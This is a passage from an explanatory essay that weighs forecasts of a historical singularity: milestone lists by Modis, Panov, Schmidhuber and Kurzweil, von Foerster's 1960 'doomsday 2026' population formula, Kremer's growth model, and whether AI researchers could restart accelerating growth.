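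Kurzweil replied to both critics. He told Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a graph with a logarithmic time axis, and that the chart was meant only to show past acceleration. He said that forecasters should plot a trend against ordinary dates, after checking that it will not level off. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he added that he used "singularity" as a metaphor based on the event horizon of a black hole, not to mean a point of infinity.

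He also explained how smooth exponential growth could still transform the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew by the same percentage, from 10 million to 20 million, and this affected far more people.

This answers Drum's question, but it also means the countdown chart gives no date for a singularity. Kurzweil's date of 2045 has to come from his forecasts of computing and brain research, whose accuracy doesn't depend on what happened in the Cambrian period. Korotayev's method avoids the technical problem because he plots rates against calendar dates and estimates the year from the data. His fits can still mislead if the lists leave out more of the distant past than of the recent past.

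### A list that memory could produce

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed historical milestones and then explained why readers should distrust the list. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts from 2040, which he calls Omega, and counts back in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread out of Africa 512 lifetimes before Omega. The bow and arrow came 256 before, agriculture 128, writing 64 and Greek democracy 32. The series continues through printing in China and the start of the Industrial Revolution to the personal computer, half a lifetime before 2040. *2006* (2007) extends the series to turning points in about 2020 and 2030.

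Schmidhuber allows each date an error of about 10%, which makes a match easier to find than it may seem. Windows of that size cover about 29% of the timeline when each interval is half as long as the last. If five candidate events are scattered at random along such a timeline, the chance that at least one falls within a window is about 82%, and he often names five or more for a single date. Some events still fall outside their windows. For example, he places the Reformation eight lifetimes before 2040, in 1400, but it began more than a century later.

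He gives two reasons for caution. He was born in 1963 and would like to see Omega, so he may have picked out patterns that put it within his lifetime. People may also give an equal amount of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. For example, a history book might give the last ten years as much space as the ten before them, the twenty before those, and the forty before those.

Suppose that exactly one important event happens every year, but people remember only the events that are 512, 256, 128 years old, and so on. The table shows which events they would list in two different years.

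| Age of the event | List made in 1000 | List made in 2000 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 488 | 1488 | 256 |
| 256 | 744 | 1744 | 128 |
| 128 | 872 | 1872 | 64 |
| 64 | 936 | 1936 | 32 |
| 32 | 968 | 1968 | 16 |
| 16 | 984 | 1984 | 8 |

Every gap is half the age of the event before it. Both authors would conclude that history was accelerating towards a singularity in their own time, although nothing had accelerated. In the form Korotayev used, the first list gives a rate of 2/(1000 − t) and the second 2/(2000 − t). His constants for the real lists, 2.054 and 1.886, are close to 2.

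Memory explains the dates less well. If it were the whole explanation, the real lists should point to a singularity in about 2000, when Modis and Panov compiled them, instead of 2029 and 2027. People may hesitate to call recent events historic, which would make the last gaps too long. Modis, for example, listed nothing between 1950 and 1995. Panov applied a different method to his own list and got a singularity in 2004, the year after he presented the list.

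Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who lists the printing press in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540. Luther did think around that time that events were speeding up.

### How independent are the two lists?

Korotayev says he seriously doubted these lists when he first saw them and still has many complaints about the events and their dates. He changed his mind because the two curves agreed so closely. Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, didn't know about each other's work. Their lists share only one event with roughly the same name and date, the origin of life. They also used none of the same sources. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists and nine more were translations into Russian.

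That last point applies only to Panov's Russian article of 2005. He added several sources to the English version, including articles from the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted. Korotayev therefore used the Russian version for his calculations.

So neither author copied the other, but they could still share a bias. Both were physicists who looked back from about the year 2000, and both wanted one list to cover billions of years. Both could have listed fewer events from the distant past because those events seemed less important from where they stood. Schmidhuber makes this objection to another of Kurzweil's charts, which combines lists from several historians who were all contemporaries.

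The small overlap between the lists could also count against Korotayev's conclusion. If both authors had detected the same turning points, their lists should share more events. Quite different events gave almost the same curve, which could result from how people space out their choices. It could also result if both lists were fair samples of a process that really did accelerate, so the agreement between the curves is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

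The closeness of the fits can't show this either, even though they account for 99.9% of the variation in each list. The ages range from a few years to billions of years, so even large irregularities in the gaps are small by comparison. Suppose someone started with the Milky Way and chose each gap at random, between 30% and 80% of the event's age. They would reach the present after about 25 events, and a straight line on logarithmic scales would typically account for 99.8% of the variation.

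Korotayev believes in the curve but does not expect an explosion in 2029. He thinks such a date marks a change from acceleration to slowdown, and that the slowdown may begin decades earlier, as it did for world population growth in the early 1970s. By contrast, Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of very long-run history, took the same curve to mean that a transformation more profound than the invention of agriculture would come around the middle of this century. Bellina and colleagues think the equations support neither reading because they leave out limits on growth, such as scarce resources. However, Korotayev's case for a slowdown rests on other evidence, mainly population and economic growth. The acceleration in AI since 2024 is evidence that not every field is slowing down.

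### Modis on AI and complexity

Modis has never accepted Kurzweil's conclusion, drawn from Modis's list, that a singularity is coming. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve. He noted that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the 20th century, and that such milestones were already overdue.

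He was right about 2025, but some of his S-curves levelled off much too soon. He thought internet use had reached its ceiling of 72% of the population in the United States, and would stop at 33% outside the United States and the European Union, at least for some years. About nine in ten Americans now use the internet, as do more than two thirds of people worldwide.

Modis (2025) updates the list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. It now covers only human history and has 14 milestones, from the use of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. He started with 128 entries, including 25 from the biochemist Paul Boyer and 25 from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. Some dates have changed a great deal. For example, the domestication of fire moved from 325,000 years ago in his earlier list to 700,000 years ago in the new one.

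Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all 14 milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is one divided by the gap that follows it, in arbitrary units. He fits a bell-shaped curve to these values and finds that complexity is now at its peak. The curve's value for AI is 0.035, which implies a gap of about 29 years (1/0.035) and puts the next milestone in about 2052. A second version, based on 56 entries that appeared more than once, gives 2050. In the first version, the two milestones after 2052 would come in about 2092 and 2163, so the gaps would lengthen.

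How he grouped the entries affects the result. He sorted them into periods that get proportionally longer the further back they are. In the version with 56 entries, he averaged the dates within each period to get a single milestone. Even evenly spaced events would produce shrinking gaps if sorted this way, because each period yields one milestone, however long it is. In the other version, a cluster of 19 entries from around 1900 became a single milestone.

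Modis takes the memory argument seriously. Someone once told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. But he argues that people should remember the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any milestones.

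This is a good reply to the worry that whole milestones have disappeared, but it does not address how people divide up the ones they remember. Modis counts the Renaissance, the printing press and the discovery of the New World as one milestone, but the internet and AI as two. A historian in 2500 might treat everything from the transistor to AI as a single computer revolution, just as we treat several thousand years of experiments with plants and animals as the invention of agriculture.

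### Lists from different centuries

Comparing lists compiled in different centuries could distinguish real acceleration from selective memory. If the hyperbola for Modis's list reflects real acceleration, a careful author in 1800 should have found gaps of about 110 years between the most recent milestones, and one in 1900 gaps of about 60 years. If selective memory produces the pattern, the gaps on both authors' lists should have shrunk to a few years by the time each was writing.

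A stricter version compares how many events different authors choose from the same period. Under the halving rule, a list written in 1800 would include two or three events between 1500 and 1750, while one written in 2000 would include only one. If the acceleration were real and both authors applied the same standard, their lists would include the same number of events from that period.

An old list is comparable with a later one only for periods that both authors knew about. An author in 1800, for example, knew nothing about dinosaurs or when farming began. Later authors may also have a good reason to drop an event, because they can see that little came of it.

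Not every old list has shrinking gaps. In 1681 the French bishop Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet divided history into twelve epochs, from the Creation to Charlemagne. The gap from the birth of Christ to Constantine is about 300 years, and the gap from Constantine to Charlemagne is almost 500. Bossuet ended the list nearly nine centuries before his own time because he planned a sequel. His choices reflect the Bible and the history of the Church more than a general rule of memory. One list is too few to refute Schmidhuber, but it shows that an author's purpose can shape a list more than distance in time does.

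Another approach would be to count something, such as patents, by a fixed rule in periods of equal length instead of listing memorable events. This would also avoid the measurement-interval effect.

People can also test the curves against what has happened since. Starting from the internet in 1995, Korotayev's formula for Modis's list puts the next four milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis has added only one, AI in 2023. But someone who believes in the pattern could match all four dates by choosing the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, the first mRNA vaccines in 2020, AI models that reason at length in 2024 and AI mathematics in 2026. To prevent this, someone would have to write down what counts as a milestone before the dates arrive.

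## World population and the date 13 November 2026

World population is a better test of whether long-run history points to a singularity than a list of milestones, because a count of people doesn't depend on what an author considers important. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, tried this test in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". That date has now passed, and the world population on that day was about 8.3 billion.

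### How they got the date

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought people might be different. People can communicate, so they can work together against hunger, disease and other hazards, and a larger population may do this better. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the size of the population, N. This leads to the formula

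N = K / (T − t)^k

where t is the date, T is the date at which N becomes infinite, and K and k are constants. If k is 1, this is the simple hyperbola introduced earlier.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, after trying to remove any that repeated others. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The .87 corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke.

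The three also estimated that, with the same equation and the population figures of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their latest data.

That 4% is misleading because, on their curve, population doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1960 but would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years. They also ran the formula backwards for fun and got a human population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

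### The forecast and the real figures

Many later writers simplify the formula by setting k to exactly 1 and raising the constant to about 215 billion person-years. The table compares both versions with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Original formula | Simplified formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
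| 2020 | 27 | 31 | 7.9 |

The margin of error is too small to explain why the forecast was wrong. If T were five and a half years later and the other constants stayed the same, the original formula would still give more than 30 billion people today.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but the growth rate had stopped following it long before. The simplified formula requires a growth rate of 1/(T − t), which is 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and almost 15% in 2020. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the actual rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020.

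For some years after 1960, population grew faster than the formula predicted. It rose above the original curve and stayed there until the mid-1990s. For about thirty years after the growth rate began to fall, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula still worked.

The formula would soon have failed even if people had kept having large families. In the countries with the highest birth rates on record, about 50 babies are born each year for every 1,000 people. If the whole world had matched them and nobody had died, population would have grown by 5% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 2007 onwards.

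Doubling times show the same turn. The dates for the first row come from Our World in Data, and most of the others come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

| Population | Period | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 billion | Early 9th to mid-16th century | Almost 700 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 1804–1927 | 123 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 1927–1974 | 47 |
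| 3 to 6 billion | 1960–1999 | 39 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 1974–2022 | 48 |

Someone who looked at this table in 1999 would have seen the time shrink in every row. On the hyperbola, the doubling that began in 1974 should have taken about 26 years. It took 48, and most demographers do not expect population ever to double again. The United Nations' latest projection, *World Population Prospects 2024*, shows population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declining. It gives an 80% chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% ten years earlier.

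The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news article on their August 2026 study. They also estimate that women worldwide now have at most about 2.2 children each, which may already be too few to replace the present generation.

Population can keep growing for decades after that point because so many young people have yet to have children. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this effect.

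### Did von Foerster believe it?

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The formula didn't, but the article's last section discusses how to hold population steady with a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. The authors calculated that this would mean halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible methods.

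The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Some governments used coercion to lower birth rates, most famously China through its one-child policy, but rates also fell steeply in countries that left the decision to families.

Von Foerster's article, the best-known calculation of a date for a singularity, may have been partly intended as a warning against such calculations. The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the article with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves, and that people should limit population growth before scarce resources limited it. This is an admirer's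 recollection, but it fits the article's last section.

Shendruk counts the article among about 280 dated predictions of doomsday since the 1st century. Unlike most of them, it gave a population figure for every year before the end, so people could see before 2026 that it was failing.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The fit was more than a coincidence, because there is a plausible reason for a larger population to grow faster. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) contrasts bacteria, which double at a steady rate when food is unlimited, with people, who can also think of ways to support more people.

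The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has three parts. In the first, total output, Y, depends on technology, A, and population, p:

Y = A p^α

The amount of land is fixed, so α is less than 1 and each extra person adds less output than the last.

In the second, people have more surviving children whenever income per person rises above subsistence, ȳ, until extra mouths push it back down. The economist Thomas Malthus described this process in 1798. Income per person is Y/p, so population settles at

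p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

In the third, each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = g p

where g is a constant. Combining the three gives

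dp/dt = (g/(1−α)) p²

whose solution is a hyperbola with C = (1−α)/g. Its growth rate is simply p/C. With C at 215 billion, every billion people add almost half a percentage point to annual growth. One billion people would grow by about 0.5% a year and three billion by about 1.4%.

Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several groups of people off from one another. If larger groups produce more ideas, those that started with more people and land should have had better technology and denser populations when Europeans arrived, around 1500 and afterwards. The order matched this prediction, with Eurasia and Africa together first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

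With so few cases, other explanations are hard to exclude. For example, Eurasia also had more plants and large animals suitable for farming. But the comparison supports the link from people to ideas, and would do so even if every estimate of ancient world population were wrong.

### Why the loop broke

Kremer's model failed in its assumption that higher incomes lead to more births. As people grew richer, they eventually began to have fewer children. The United Nations reports that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. Parents no longer needed to have six children to see three grow up. They also spent longer educating each child, women could earn more outside the home, and contraception made it easier to plan a family.

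Kremer's paper allowed for this in a fuller version of the model, where population growth rises with income when people are poor and falls once they are rich enough. At that point, better technology raises living standards instead of increasing the population.

Rising income cannot be the whole explanation. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that much of the recent decline has been in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated people, who used to have the most children. They found no country or territory where the long-term trend had clearly levelled off.

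If population stops growing, p in the model's equation for technology becomes a constant. Technology then grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and there is no singularity. If population falls, that percentage falls too.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko offers a different reason why the hyperbolic growth had to end. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), he argues that the pattern should break down once the time population takes to grow by a fixed factor has shrunk to about the length of a human life. That fits what happened, although it does not explain why people chose smaller families.

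### Later dates for the singularity

Several researchers have repeated the calculation with newer data or different methods. Their dates are spread over half a century.

| Calculation | What it uses | Date when the formula becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) | Population since the year 1 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population, 0–1998 | 2078 |
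| Johansen and Sornette, final estimate | Population and economic data | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman (2020) | World output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |

Johansen and Sornette show why the dates vary so much. They fixed T at 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got a reasonable fit each time. A later date makes the curve rise more gently, but a larger exponent largely offsets this by making it steeper. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that quicken as the singularity approaches, and compared population with world output and share prices. They acknowledged that the extra flexibility was bound to improve the fit.

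They took the singularity in 2052 as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, not as a forecast of an infinite population. They thought the transition might already have begun, because population growth had peaked in about 1970. But if it began some eighty years before 2052, it is unclear what that date refers to.

Yakovenko's formula avoids infinity by replacing the time left until T with

√((T − t)² + τ²)

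where τ is 32 years. Far from T this makes almost no difference, but near T it turns the singularity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. His data have 8.06 billion people in 2023. At the recent growth of about 70 million a year, the world would already have passed his peak during 2026.

His curve is also symmetrical, so it falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, the same as in 1998. The fall results from squaring T − t, which gives the same value for years equally far before and after T. It isn't based on evidence about future births and deaths. The United Nations expects the population to still be growing in 2062.

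In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied total world output instead of population. Output can keep accelerating after births fall if each person produces more. He also treated growth as partly random, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects growth in every later century. His model therefore gives a range of dates, with a median of 2047.

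Roodman did not think output would become infinite either. He saw the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and noted that a model that included the depletion of natural resources could end in collapse instead. Growth in recent decades was slower than his model predicted.

### How good are the ancient figures?

All these calculations except the one behind Yakovenko's date rely on estimates of how many people lived a thousand or more years ago. A few ancient states counted their subjects. Chinese officials, for example, recorded almost 60 million people in AD 2. For most of the world nobody left a count, so historians guess how densely people lived in each region and multiply by its area.

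Estimates of world population range from about 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BCE, and from about 170 million to about 400 million for the year 1. Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million people two thousand years ago, but the series that Our World in Data uses does not reach 250 million until the early 9th century.

These differences affect the shape of the curve as well as its height. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people in the year 1 and 445 million in 1600, almost a fivefold increase. According to Johansen and Sornette's figures, population only doubled in that time, from 300 to 600 million, with long periods of no net growth. If those figures are right, the formula gives only about a third of the true population in the year 1, and its close fit to the data of 1960 was partly luck.

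Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made the most thorough case against the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that most figures for the period before about 1500 are too speculative to show that growth sped up in step with the size of the population or economy. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single change at that time would explain this as well as a feedback loop that had been running for ten thousand years.

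Yakovenko's analysis partly supports Garfinkel, although it relies on some of the same uncertain figures. He finds that the population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and that growth then slowly accelerated. In about 1700 the number of people added each year suddenly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 fits only from then until 2000.

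On this reading, von Foerster's curve describes only three centuries rather than two thousand years. Those centuries also have the best data, so the acceleration in them is real. But three centuries that include one industrial revolution are weak evidence for a law of history.

### Hanson's exponential eras

If growth did not follow one smooth curve, it may have passed through separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), where he fitted three such eras to two million years of world output.

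| Era | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, the shift to industry is unfinished, so growth should rise further before it settles.

The economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" that another era could begin within a century, with output doubling within days. If the next jump were as large as the last, the economy would double about every two weeks.

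Under the hyperbolic model, growth should already be speeding up year by year. It has not done so since the 1960s, which is strong evidence against that model. In Hanson's model, by contrast, decades without much acceleration are normal, and the next change would come with little warning in the growth figures.

That makes his model harder to refute. It is based on only two transitions, too few to estimate when or whether a third will come. Its figures for hunters are even less reliable than those for the Roman Empire. Its advantage is that each transition has a recognisable cause, first farming and later coal-powered machines. A forecast of a third transition needs a similar cause, and Hanson and many others have suggested machines that can do the work of people.

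### Could AI close the loop again?

Kremer's loop needed more people because only people could have ideas. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a richer society could get more ideas by spending money on computers, without having more children. Alexander (2019) raises this possibility in *1960* after arguing that the fall in population growth had cancelled von Foerster's singularity.

Ideas would then create wealth, wealth would pay for AI systems that do research, and those systems would produce more ideas. This loop could run much faster than the old one, because a child takes more than twenty years to become a scientist, whereas a company can build a data centre in a year or two and fill it with copies of a trained model almost at once. Yakovenko's limit, the length of a human life, would no longer apply.

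Whether growth would run away depends on how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. Suppose that R is the number of AI researchers and

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) R

where δ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder. If β is 0, this is Kremer's equation for technology with machines in place of people. Now suppose that R rises in proportion to A, because better technology makes AI researchers cheaper and society richer. The equation becomes

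dA/dt = c A^(2−β)

where c is another constant. This is the growth equation discussed earlier with φ = 2 − β, so growth is hyperbolic only if β is less than 1.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With those values, the loop would keep accelerating in chip design but not in the wider economy. The threshold would be easier to reach if companies also reinvested their profits in more machines, because R would then grow faster than A.

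The tasks AI cannot do could also limit the loop. If people still had to do a tenth of the research, and could do it no faster than before, even infinitely fast AI could make research as a whole only ten times as fast. Experiments, chip factories and power stations could limit it in the same way. The recent speed-up in AI progress is evidence that the link from AI to better AI may be getting stronger, but we can infer little from it about β for medicine, farming or construction.

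This is the best reason to think that the population slowdown did not end the possibility of a singularity, and it does not depend on the date 2026.87. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's three constants summarise births and deaths before 1960 and contain no information about how well a computer can do research or how much its chips cost. Anyone who expects AI to close the feedback loop has to estimate those things directly, and their estimates would be unaffected even if every population figure from before 1700 were wrong.
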